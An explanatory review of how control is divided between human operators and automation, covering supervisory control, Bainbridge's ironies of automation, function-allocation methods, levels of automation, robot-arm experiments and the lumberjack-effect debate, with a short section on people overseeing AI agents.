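# The human operator in automated systems: how control and problem solving are divided between people and machines

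## From operating a process to supervising one

Automation gives a machine work that a person used to do, such as holding an aircraft level, keeping a reactor at the right temperature or reading a scan. Someone usually stays on to set the machine's goals, watch it work and take over when it fails. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used the term human operator for anyone who intentionally interacts with a machine to produce a result. That definition covers pilots, control-room staff, drivers and now programmers who direct AI agents. The operator and the machine form a joint system, and much of human factors, the study of how well people and equipment suit each other, concerns that system's performance.

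Engineers call the division of tasks between person and machine function allocation. Traditionally, each task went either to the person or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Later schemes allow degrees in between.

A chemical plant is one example of how automation changes the operator's work. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested people on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A pump moves liquid methanol from a storage tank towards the reactor, and nitrogen flows into the tank to keep the pressure up. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure drops. Air can then get into the tank, and in the worst case the tank implodes.

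Under manual control, the operator holds that pressure by reading the gauge, opening the nitrogen valve a little, watching what the pressure does, and correcting. This is a closed loop, because the result of each action guides the next. When the operator switches the valve to Auto, a computer reads the pressure and moves the valve, and the operator only has to set the target pressure.

That arrangement is supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave it a strict and a loose definition. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop through its own sensors and valves. In the loose sense, a computer only has to condense raw data into a display or expand a short command into detailed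 actions, even if it doesn't respond to new information by itself. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed work and report back a summary.

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's job into five tasks. In the formaldehyde plant they look roughly like this:

- **Plan:** decide how much to produce, what pressure the tank needs and when to shut down.
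- **Instruct:** enter those targets into the computer.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic control run and make small adjustments to the targets.
- **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop, for example by switching the nitrogen valve to Manual after a fault.
- **Learn:** work out from the shift's events what to plan differently next time.

The delays between the operator's tasks vary. The operator moves between monitoring and adjusting almost immediately, gives new instructions some time after an intervention, and may not use what they learn to change the plans until much later. A person and a computer can also share a single task. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in extreme conditions, while people took the follow-up actions and handled milder failures entirely themselves.

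### Awareness, workload and the loop

To intervene well, the operator needs situation awareness, the technical term for knowing what is going on. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, gave the term its standard definition in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives that definition as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they are likely to do next. In the plant, the operator perceives that the tank pressure is falling, comprehends that the nitrogen supply has failed and the gauge is fine, and projects that the tank will draw in air unless the pump slows down. An operator can easily see the pressure fall without understanding why or foreseeing what will happen next.

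Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, described workload as the toll on the operator of doing what the job requires, which may take the form of fatigue, stress or accidents. Hart and her colleagues developed the NASA-TLX rating scale to measure it. According to NASA's manual, the operator rates six sources of load from 0 to 100 after a task. The operator also compares the sources in all 15 possible pairs, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A source's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the ratings divided by 15.

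Here are invented answers from an operator who spent a night watching the plant run automatically. A high performance rating means the operator thinks the work went badly.

| Source of load | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
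| Frustration | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **880** |

The score is 880 / 15, or about 59. Some researchers skip the weights and average the ratings, which here would give 48. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions, with mixed results on which was more sensitive. She also thought the field was far from a general "redline", a score above which workload is too high. So a 59 means little by itself, though it can help a designer compare one display or shift pattern with another.

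Hart reported that undemanding vigilance tasks can carry an extremely high workload because they are boring. She also found that workload and situation awareness rose together in some studies, moved in opposite directions in others and were unrelated in the rest. A low workload score is therefore not evidence that the operator knows what the plant is doing.

An operator who no longer follows or controls the process closely enough to step in effectively is out of the loop. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, traced the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which left it undefined. They found that some later writers used it for a person who had given up physical control, with hands off the wheel, and others for a person who had stopped paying attention. They took both meanings into account and added a middle position,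 "on the loop", for someone who has handed over the controls but still monitors the situation. The distinction matters in a control room, where all the operators have given up manual control of the valves but only some have stopped monitoring the process. Merat and colleagues also cited experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots who were not flying manually were slower to notice changes in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had kept flying by hand.

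### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervisors end up in this position. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and want to remove as much of the human work as possible, yet designers' own errors are a major source of operating problems. Designers also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, rather than a set chosen to suit a person. In a process plant, the computer may handle normal running while people handle start-up and abnormal conditions.

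Most of the time, the operator's remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

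The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, yet the operator is supposed to check it. The computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more variables, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not be able to do even that if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough. Good control can also hide a fault. If something slowly goes wrong with the nitrogen supply, the controller opens the valve further to compensate, and the pressure reading stays normal until the valve is fully open.

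When a fault occurs, the operator has to take over. Bainbridge described how experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so after a long spell of monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, the operator may then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it.

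Knowledge fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the process that comes from controlling it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must respond to a sudden alarm does not have that time. By then, something is already wrong with the process and unusual actions are required, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

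Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest spending on operator training, because operators of a very reliable plant get almost none of the daily practice that frequent alarms provide. Simulators help only in part, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for solving problems. The people monitoring automated plants in her day had previously operated plants manually, and she worried that the next generation would lack those skills.

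The paper argues from selected studies and reports no measurements of its own, and some of the studies it cites are evidence against its conclusion. In one, manual control gave better results on a single control loop, but an autopilot did better in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they did not have to fly at the same time. The conclusion also depends on the process needing a person in an emergency. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would let the machine do it. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work, and that if none was available and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The ironies apply most strongly between these extremes, to an aircraft in flight or a plant that cannot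 simply stop, where the operator has a few minutes to understand the fault and act.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's reasoning to people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. They argue that extended use of agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. Unlike a plant operator, who compares a pressure with a target, an agent's overseer has to judge plans, code and prose that often have no single right answer and arrive faster than anyone can read them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes this as a move from supervising processes to evaluating generated work, in which users may keep approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports from software developers and on research into older kinds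 of automation, so the evidence about agents in particular is still limited.

### What to compare the pair with

Whether supervision works depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a person alone gets 80 cases in 100 right, a machine alone gets 90, and the two together get 86. That result is a success compared with the person alone but a failure compared with the machine alone.

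*Complementarity* is the name for passing the strictest test, in which the pair does better than either member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it in terms of losses, meaning the size of the errors that each makes on the same task:

loss of the pair < min(loss of the person, loss of the machine)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI and compared their performance with both standards. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.53 (roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores). They did worse than the better of the person and the AI, with g = −0.35. This second result includes only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone, and results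 varied widely between studies. Still, the same researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI.

Some human-machine pairs outperform both the person and the machine working separately. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an inventory-control experiment in which people working with a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the two working separately, a gain of about 10%. Both the person and the model had recommendations from a conventional optimisation algorithm in every condition, including when they worked separately.

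The right standard depends on the alternative. If the law or the public insists on a person in charge, it makes sense to ask whether that person does better with the machine than alone. An owner who could let the machine run unattended needs to know whether the operator adds anything, which requires a comparison with the machine alone.

None of these comparisons, made on an overall average, separates routine work from failures, and Bainbridge's argument is about failures. If p is the share of hours in which something goes wrong, then

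average loss = (1 − p) × routine loss + p × loss in a failure

Whether automation reduces waste at the formaldehyde plant depends on how often the nitrogen fails, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a normal hour spoils 10 units of product under manual control and 6 under automatic control. An hour in which the nitrogen fails spoils 100 units if the operator has been controlling the pressure by hand and 1,000 if the operator has been out of the loop. If the nitrogen fails in one hour in a thousand, manual control spoils about 10.1 units an hour on average and automatic control about 7.0. If it fails in one hour in a hundred, the averages are 10.9 and 15.9. The losses are equal at about one hour in 226. A trial too short to include a failure would favour automation whatever the failure rate.

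Researchers therefore have to cause failures on purpose. In one scenario, Amazu and colleagues made the automatic pressure control fail 60 seconds into the run. They timed how long participants took to switch the nitrogen valve from Auto to Manual, how long to set it correctly and how long to clear the low-pressure alarm, and they ranked the outcomes from a safe tank to an implosion. These are sensible measures of a take-over, but the 92 participants, many of them chemical engineering students, waited only a minute for the failure, while Bainbridge's operator may have waited for months. An experiment that leaves out this wait will probably make people look better prepared than they would be in a real plant.

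## Rules for dividing tasks between people and machines

Bainbridge complained that operators are left with the tasks designers could not automate. Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, called this relegation and observed that almost nobody checks whether the remaining tasks form a workable job. Function allocation methods attempt to decide deliberately which tasks go to people and which go to machines.

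### The Fitts list

The oldest method comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. He and his nine co-authors wanted a general answer to how people and machines should divide responsibility, so they listed what each did better. The list has 11 entries, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. Slightly shortened, they are:

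| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
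| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

On a literal reading, designers should automate the right-hand column and leave the left-hand column to people. In the formaldehyde plant, the computer would keep the tank pressure steady, which is quick and repetitive work, and the operator would figure out why the nitrogen had stopped.

The 1951 report was more cautious than many of its followers. It compared people with "present-day machines", said that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and also mentioned cost, training and the upkeep of skills. Some entries in its list are now out of date, since few people would still rate human memory above a database.

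Designers also found the list hard to use. Knee and Schryver point out that an engineer cannot write "inductive reasoning" into a specification, and that the list gives no way to predict how following it would affect a design. It also has no category for tasks that people and machines both do well, or that neither does well.

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains which functions people have already automated. They argue that it captures the main regularity, that people automate a function when a machine does it better, and that the later, more detailed models each cover only a narrow set of cases. This is a reasonable defence of the list as history, but knowing which tasks machines tend to take over doesn't help much with Bainbridge's problem of how to design the job that remains.

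### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a procedure for dividing control-room tasks between people and machines in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983). According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson and colleagues, 2025), a review by NRC staff, the procedure is based on two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. It is seldom both, so designers have to divide most of the work between people and machines.

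Pulliam and colleagues turned this into a sequence of steps for each function:

1. Ask whether automation is mandatory, and whether it is technically feasible. Checklists cover conditions that harm people, such as radiation and extreme temperatures, and human limits such as strength and reaction time.
2. Ask whether a person must do the task, and whether a person can.
3. If the function does not fit either as a whole, partition it again and consider the pieces.
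4. For whatever is still open, ask whether automation or human performance is preferable.
5. Reconsider the result for "cognitive support", meaning whatever the operator needs to keep an adequate understanding of the plant.
6. For functions that go to automation, specify the role that remains for the person.

If a fault requires a shutdown within a second, the shutdown goes to a machine at the first step, because nobody reacts reliably at that speed. The decision about when to restart will probably reach the fourth step.

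The fourth step depends on a comparison that Knee and Schryver call the balance of value. The designer estimates how well a person and the available machine would each perform the function, and plots the two estimates against each other. Functions that both would perform badly fall in one corner of the plot, which shows a problem that the Fitts list would not have revealed. The fifth step departs further from Fitts because it gives designers a reason to involve the operator in something the machine could do alone. Knee and Schryver also include emotional needs in this step, such as feeling in control and knowing that others value the work.

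After drafting a division of tasks, the design team checks whether people can meet the performance requirements, the cost is acceptable, operators have enough cognitive support, and the job is satisfying. If the division fails, the team tries another. Pulliam and colleagues called allocation an "intractable problem" that gets worse as systems become more complex, and hoped their method would at least make designers consider it in an orderly way.

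### Levels and stages of automation

A designer can also give a machine part of a decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked the possibilities on a ten-level scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later condensed roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
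3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without reference to the person.

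SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a familiar related scale for driving. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. A level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its permitted conditions, and a level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions. Moving from level 2 to level 3 may not change how the car steers or brakes, but it shifts the job of watching the road from the driver to the car.

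A single scale of automation poorly describes a machine that does a lot of one kind of work and little of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

Imagine a monitor in an intensive care unit, attached to a patient whose blood pressure begins to fall.

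- **Gathering information:** a sensor in an artery measures the pressure continuously, and the monitor sounds an alert when the average drops below 65 mmHg. Otherwise a nurse would take readings with a cuff from time to time.
- **Analysing it:** software combines the pressure with heart rate, temperature and blood tests. It displays a probable diagnosis of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that can widen the blood vessels, and ranks bleeding as less likely.
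- **Choosing an action:** the system recommends noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the vessels, and a starting dose.
- **Carrying it out:** an infusion pump delivers the drug at that rate.

A hospital could automate the first stage almost completely and leave the other three to its staff. If it automates further, it still has to decide who has authority. At level 4, the screen shows one dose and the nurse programs the pump. At level 5, the nurse presses a button to approve the dose. At level 6, the pump starts after, say, a minute unless someone stops it. At level 7, the pump starts and the nurse gets a message.

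The choice matters most when an error enters at an early stage. The pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If someone lowers the bed and leaves the sensor on its pole, the reading falls even though the patient's pressure has not fallen. With only the alert automated, a nurse comes over, finds a patient who looks well and checks the sensor. With all four stages at level 7, the false reading leads to a false diagnosis, and the pump gives a drug that raises a normal blood pressure. At level 5, the outcome depends on whether the nurse checks the reading or just the recommendation, which may look sensible for a patient with sepsis.

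Dickerson and colleagues conclude from the four-stage model that automation suits the earlier work of perceiving and identifying, while people should keep authority over decisions. Here that would mean automating the alert, and perhaps the diagnosis, but letting a clinician decide the dose.

### What the regulator's staff found in 2025

Dickerson and colleagues examined whether research since 1983 gave the NRC grounds to update its guidance. They searched three databases for 64 terms and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. After screening by title, abstract and full text, and searching reference lists, they kept 123.

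To keep the job manageable, the literature search left out the results of any term that returned more than 1,000 hits, a rule that most affects broad topics such as function allocation. Checking the reference lists for missed work turned up 44 suitable sources. The search also excluded research on driving, which was judged too different from running a plant.

The largest group of the 123 sources, just over 39%, was clearly qualitative and described possible divisions of work without any measure for choosing between them. Nearly 25% of the sources were quantitative, often using models or simulations, and mixed methods fell in between. The kind of method had almost no correlation with the year of publication (r = 0.04), so the field has not moved steadily from description to measurement.

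The sources overwhelmingly recommended moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6, and many warned against automating everything possible. This is a count of recommendations, so it can't show how much better a plant runs at level 5 than at level 8.

Dickerson and colleagues saw the influence of the Fitts list in many of the papers, though few cited it by name. They think a fixed list may have no role in future task allocation, because machines now match or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. They would still compare the strengths and limits of the person and the machine, but they would do so for the particular situation and allow the division of tasks to change during operation.

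Nearly all the papers on keeping people in the loop still reserved decisions for people. Dickerson and colleagues say this is because current machines lack the necessary judgment and expertise. Fitts and his co-authors made the same kind of claim about "present-day machines", and it weakens as AI improves. The papers' other reason is that operators who never decide anything lose skill and awareness, which doesn't depend on machines being worse than people at making decisions.

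In new reactor designs, some functions go to neither a person nor a computer. Dickerson and colleagues describe a leak in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor runs through tubes and boils a separate supply of water. When a tube breaks, the reactor normally shuts down automatically, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, which automation could partly take over. Meanwhile, natural circulation keeps water moving over the fuel without anyone controlling it. A maintenance worker can still disable this passive cooling by leaving the wrong valve closed, long before the cooling is needed.

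### Does dividing tasks make sense?

Some critics, including Jordan (1963, quoted by de Winter and Dodou), object to comparing people and machines at all, as these methods do. Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct, but he thought of people and machines as complementary, each contributing different things. A comparison needs a common measure, such as speed or error rate, and the usual measures come from engineering. Describing a person in these terms makes them look like a rather poor machine and omits whatever the measures don't capture.

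Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, make a more practical objection to allocation methods. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation transforms the work, so that people have to adapt their skills and routines, whereas allocation methods assume that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave everything else as it was. They would replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?"

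A study by Roth and colleagues, which Knee and Schryver describe, supports them. Technicians diagnosed faults in electromechanical equipment with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Although the program could in theory do the reasoning, technician and program together did worse when the technician only supplied information and followed directions. Technicians had to step in whenever something came up that the program's builders had not anticipated, and passive technicians generally failed to do so.

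In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) make a related criticism of levels, calling the concept incomplete and insufficient for designing human-machine teams, largely because it neglects interdependence, or how each member's work depends on the others'. For example, two infusion pumps might both operate at level 5, waiting for a nurse to approve each dose. If only one has a record of the drug that a doctor injected by hand five minutes ago, the other is more dangerous.

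Levels still have defenders. *Are AI tools going to be the new designers* proposes its own scale for AI tools in product design. It follows the human-factors researcher David Kaber in treating the level as a characteristic of the design, meant to guide designers. That seems right, within limits. A hospital that orders a level 5 pump has told the manufacturer that the pump must wait for approval.

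Predicting how well people will work with that pump is harder. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning welcome his adding teamwork and trust to the models, but they stress how much data such predictions need. They cite a 1985 assessment by Price, who found a "general weakness of applicability" in allocation methods. The methods assumed that large quantities of data on human performance were available and could be adjusted to the conditions of a new design. A level of automation can therefore specify who has authority over an action, but the details that Johnson and colleagues care about have to come from elsewhere, usually from trying the system out.

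### Two experiments with robot arms

Two experiments from 2026 compared ways of dividing the same physical task between a person and a machine. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people wore a virtual-reality headset and collected rocks with a simulated arm on a lunar rover. In manual mode, they steered the arm with a controller. In supervisory mode, they looked at a rock or a destination and pressed a button, and the arm completed the action automatically. Each person used both modes with an easy target (a platform 30 cm square) and a hard one (a 10 cm square on that platform), at three levels of distraction from audio messages that required a response.

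Supervisory control cut the average time per rock from 47.65 to 18.43 seconds and the workload score from 32.54 to 18.26. Most of the time saved came from grasping, which fell from 27.8 to 6.6 seconds. Part of that drop is probably due to the different timing rules for the two modes. In manual mode, the clock started with the person's first movement command, so the time would include driving the arm back for the next rock. In supervisory mode, it started only once the arm was back in its waiting position.

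Which mode was more accurate depended on the target. On the large platform, every placement succeeded in both modes, and the supervised arm came a little closer to the centre. On the small square, people steering by hand successfully placed 135 of 144 rocks (93.8%) and missed the centre by 2.43 cm on average, while the supervised arm placed 126 (87.5%) and missed by an average of 4.12 cm.

He and colleagues suggest combining the modes, with the robot doing routine work and the person making the final adjustments. They did not test this. Their average times for supervised grasping and manual placement add up to about 26.5 seconds per rock, not counting any time lost in switching, so the combination could keep most of the gain in speed.

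The eye-tracking data also fit Dekker and Woods's argument, since handing over the movement changed where people looked. People steering by hand spent 32% of their viewing time on the gripper and 20% on the platform. Under supervisory control, people spent 8% on the gripper and 39% on the platform.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, used a real two-armed robot and a mock-up of a building façade. Ten people new to the equipment drilled holes, placed brackets and fastened screws, either controlling the arms themselves through virtual reality or sharing the work with the robot. The robot also did each task alone, following fixed rules. Each task had 100 trials under each type of control. Success rates were lowest under manual control, higher under shared control and highest under automatic control: 53%, 82% and 96% for drilling;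 4%, 81% and 97% for brackets; and 3%, 68% and 93% for screws. For drilling, the workload score was 61.7 under manual control and 32.9 under shared control.

A further experiment gave the person one more stage of the drilling at a time:

| Stages done by the person | Success | Average tilt of the hole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.8° |
| Choosing the target | 92% | 2.5° |
| The above and the rough approach | 88% | 3.0° |
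| The above and fine alignment | 72% | 12.2° |
| The above and drilling | 58% | 14.5° |
| The above and withdrawing the drill | 53% | 15.0° |

Giving fine alignment to the person worsened the results most. In the main experiment the person also did three of the five stages, choosing the target, making the rough approach and withdrawing the drill, but success was 82% and the tilt only 2.2°. The comparison isn't exact, because operators in the main experiment had more freedom to recover from mistakes, but it suggests that the share of the work a machine does doesn't predict the result well unless we also know which stages it does. The fall in average depth from 49.8 to 31.2 mm in the last row is puzzling, because the only additional manual stage was withdrawing the drill. Something other than the division of stages may have differed.

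Manual control worked better for precise positioning on the moon, but the robot did better on the façade. Under the Fitts list, the machine would do this task in both cases. Feedback is a likely explanation for the difference. The construction robot used a camera to keep correcting its position as it approached the wall. The lunar arm moved to where the person had been looking, with any error from the eye tracker, and released the rock without checking. A person steering by hand could see the rock drifting off target and correct it.

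So far the façade results favour full automation, but the lighting was good and the robot could see its target. Chen and colleagues then disturbed the drilling task, with 100 new trials of each mode in each condition:

| Condition | Shared control | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 82% | 96% |
| Falling objects | 82% | 93% |
| Target 25% hidden | 81% | 91% |
| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
| Changing coloured light | 76% | 63% |
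| Target 50% hidden | 77% | 56% |
| Robot's own arm in the way | 75% | 47% |
| Other moving objects | 74% | 42% |
| Target 75% hidden | 73% | 33% |

Automatic control did better when the disturbance was brief or mild, but shared control did better when it persisted. Under shared control, the person could reinterpret the scene, correct the aim and try again, none of which the automatic mode allowed.

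A builder's choice of mode should therefore depend on how often conditions are bad. If every hole is either undisturbed or 75% hidden, automatic control drills more good holes when fewer than about 26% of them are partly hidden, and shared control drills more when the share is higher. A robot that could try again from another angle would raise this threshold, as would an operator less skilled than these ten. More practice with the equipment would probably lower it.

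## What happens to performance as more is automated

The façade robot did best working alone in good conditions, but working alone gave the worst results when something kept blocking its view. Many human-factors researchers expect a similar pattern in automation generally, with more automation improving routine performance but making performance worse when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. DOA stands for degree of automation, meaning how many stages of a task the machine does and how much of each.

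One example is a navigation system that guides a surgeon's instruments. While it works, a more automated version should make the surgeon faster and more accurate and reduce their workload. But if it makes an error, the surgeon should do worse than one using a less automated version. The hypothesized reason is that people lose situation awareness as the machine does more, so they are less prepared when it fails.

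A designer needs to know at what point recovery starts to get worse as more is automated. If it gets steadily worse with each addition, every gain in routine work comes with poorer recovery. If it stays level up to some point and then drops, the designer can automate up to that point without making recovery worse.

### Pooling 18 experiments

Three of that paper's four authors had tested the hypothesis in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

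The researchers first ranked the conditions within each experiment. Manual work got rank 0. A system ranked higher than another if it covered a later stage, worked at a higher level within a stage, or both. This rule can't rank every pair of systems. For example, one hospital monitor might make the diagnosis by itself, while another only suggests a few possible doses. The first does more of an early stage and the second does a little of a later one, so neither is clearly more automated. None of the 18 experiments contained such a comparison.

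They then ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Suppose operators at the formaldehyde plant work by hand, then with software that diagnoses faults, and then with software that also controls the valves. If they spoil slightly different amounts of product in the last two conditions, but the difference isn't significant, those conditions tie.

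| Condition | Automation rank | Units spoiled per hour | Performance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis and control | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of conditions and asks whether the more automated one also did better:

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the number of pairs, C the number on which the rankings agree, D the number on which they disagree, and T₁ and T₂ the number of ties in each ranking. There are three conditions and therefore three pairs, so N is 3. Performance was better in both automated conditions than in manual work, so C is 2 and D is 0. The two automated conditions tied in performance, so T₁ is 0 and T₂ is 1. That gives τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau would have been 1 if performance had been significantly better in the third condition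 than in the second, and −1 if performance had fallen with each increase in automation.

Tau therefore measures how consistently performance changes with automation, not how much it changes. Cutting the waste from 10 units to 6 counts the same as cutting it from 10 to 9.9, provided both differences are statistically significant. A large difference can also count as a tie if the experiment is too small for it to reach significance.

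The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | < .001 |
| Return to manual work after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

All four have the sign the hypothesis predicts. The benefit for routine work has the strongest support, with only one of the 16 experiments showing the opposite. The effect on workload narrowly misses the usual .05 threshold for significance. Workload fell with automation in six experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four.

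The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction as evidence. Two-tailed tests, which count a change in either direction, would double the p-values, to about .06 for recovery and .10 for awareness. Only the result for routine performance would remain significant at the .05 level. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the researchers had a prediction, and Bainbridge had given reasons for it decades earlier. But nine experiments are few for a general claim about what happens when automation fails.

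The awareness figure also combines two kinds of evidence. Some experiments asked people what they knew about the system. For others, the researchers inferred a loss of awareness from errors, such as following wrong advice without noticing it was wrong.

The researchers found no intermediate degree of automation that improved people's routine performance without making them perform worse when the automation failed. This counts against the recommendation of moderate automation made by many papers in the NRC's review, though a middle level may still be a reasonable compromise.

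### The line between diagnosis and action

The researchers looked for a point at which more automation makes performance much worse when people return to manual work. They proposed that it lies between automating the analysis of information and automating the choice of action. Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of that point. In these, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for the return to manual work, compared with .509 and −.337 overall.

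Their explanation is that people remember and understand better what they have worked out for themselves. In the intensive-care example, the important difference is between software that only displays "probable sepsis" and software that also recommends noradrenaline. A nurse or doctor who still has to choose the drug has a reason to check whether the diagnosis fits the patient, while one who is shown a recommended drug can accept it without checking. The researchers advised that operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where manual recovery matters a lot.

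This is plausible, and it is more useful to a designer than "automate moderately", but the evidence is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, so the −.90 is an average of two values. Members of the meta-analysis team had run both experiments. The researchers also found the line by searching the data for something that would separate strong effects from weak ones. Such a search can turn up a pattern by chance, so the result needs a fresh test.

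### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber identified the four experiments that used anyone else: two with military personnel, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. For routine performance, the taus in these four were −.816, 0, 0 and 1, an average of about .05. The other twelve taus average about .66. Four values this scattered can't show whether the benefit carries over to professionals. Of these four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured the return to manual work, and its tau for that was 0.

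Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis on licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The automation was a computerised procedure system, which helped the crew work through the steps of a test. Eight crews each worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

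In each run, when the crew tested the pressure-relief valves, one stuck open. The remedy was to close a second valve, the block valve, on the same line. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, and then an automatic reactor shutdown, each forced the crew to deal with the faulty valve again while other problems built up.

More automation had no detectable effect on how well the crews handled the failure or on their workload. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness scores rose with automation, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in those scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex plants should be cautious about predictions from simple laboratory tasks.

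Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, because the plant had failed while the automation kept working. They argued that the experimenters would have had to remove the procedure system mid-task or make it recommend a wrong step. A working system that helps people manage faults could well improve how they manage a stuck valve.

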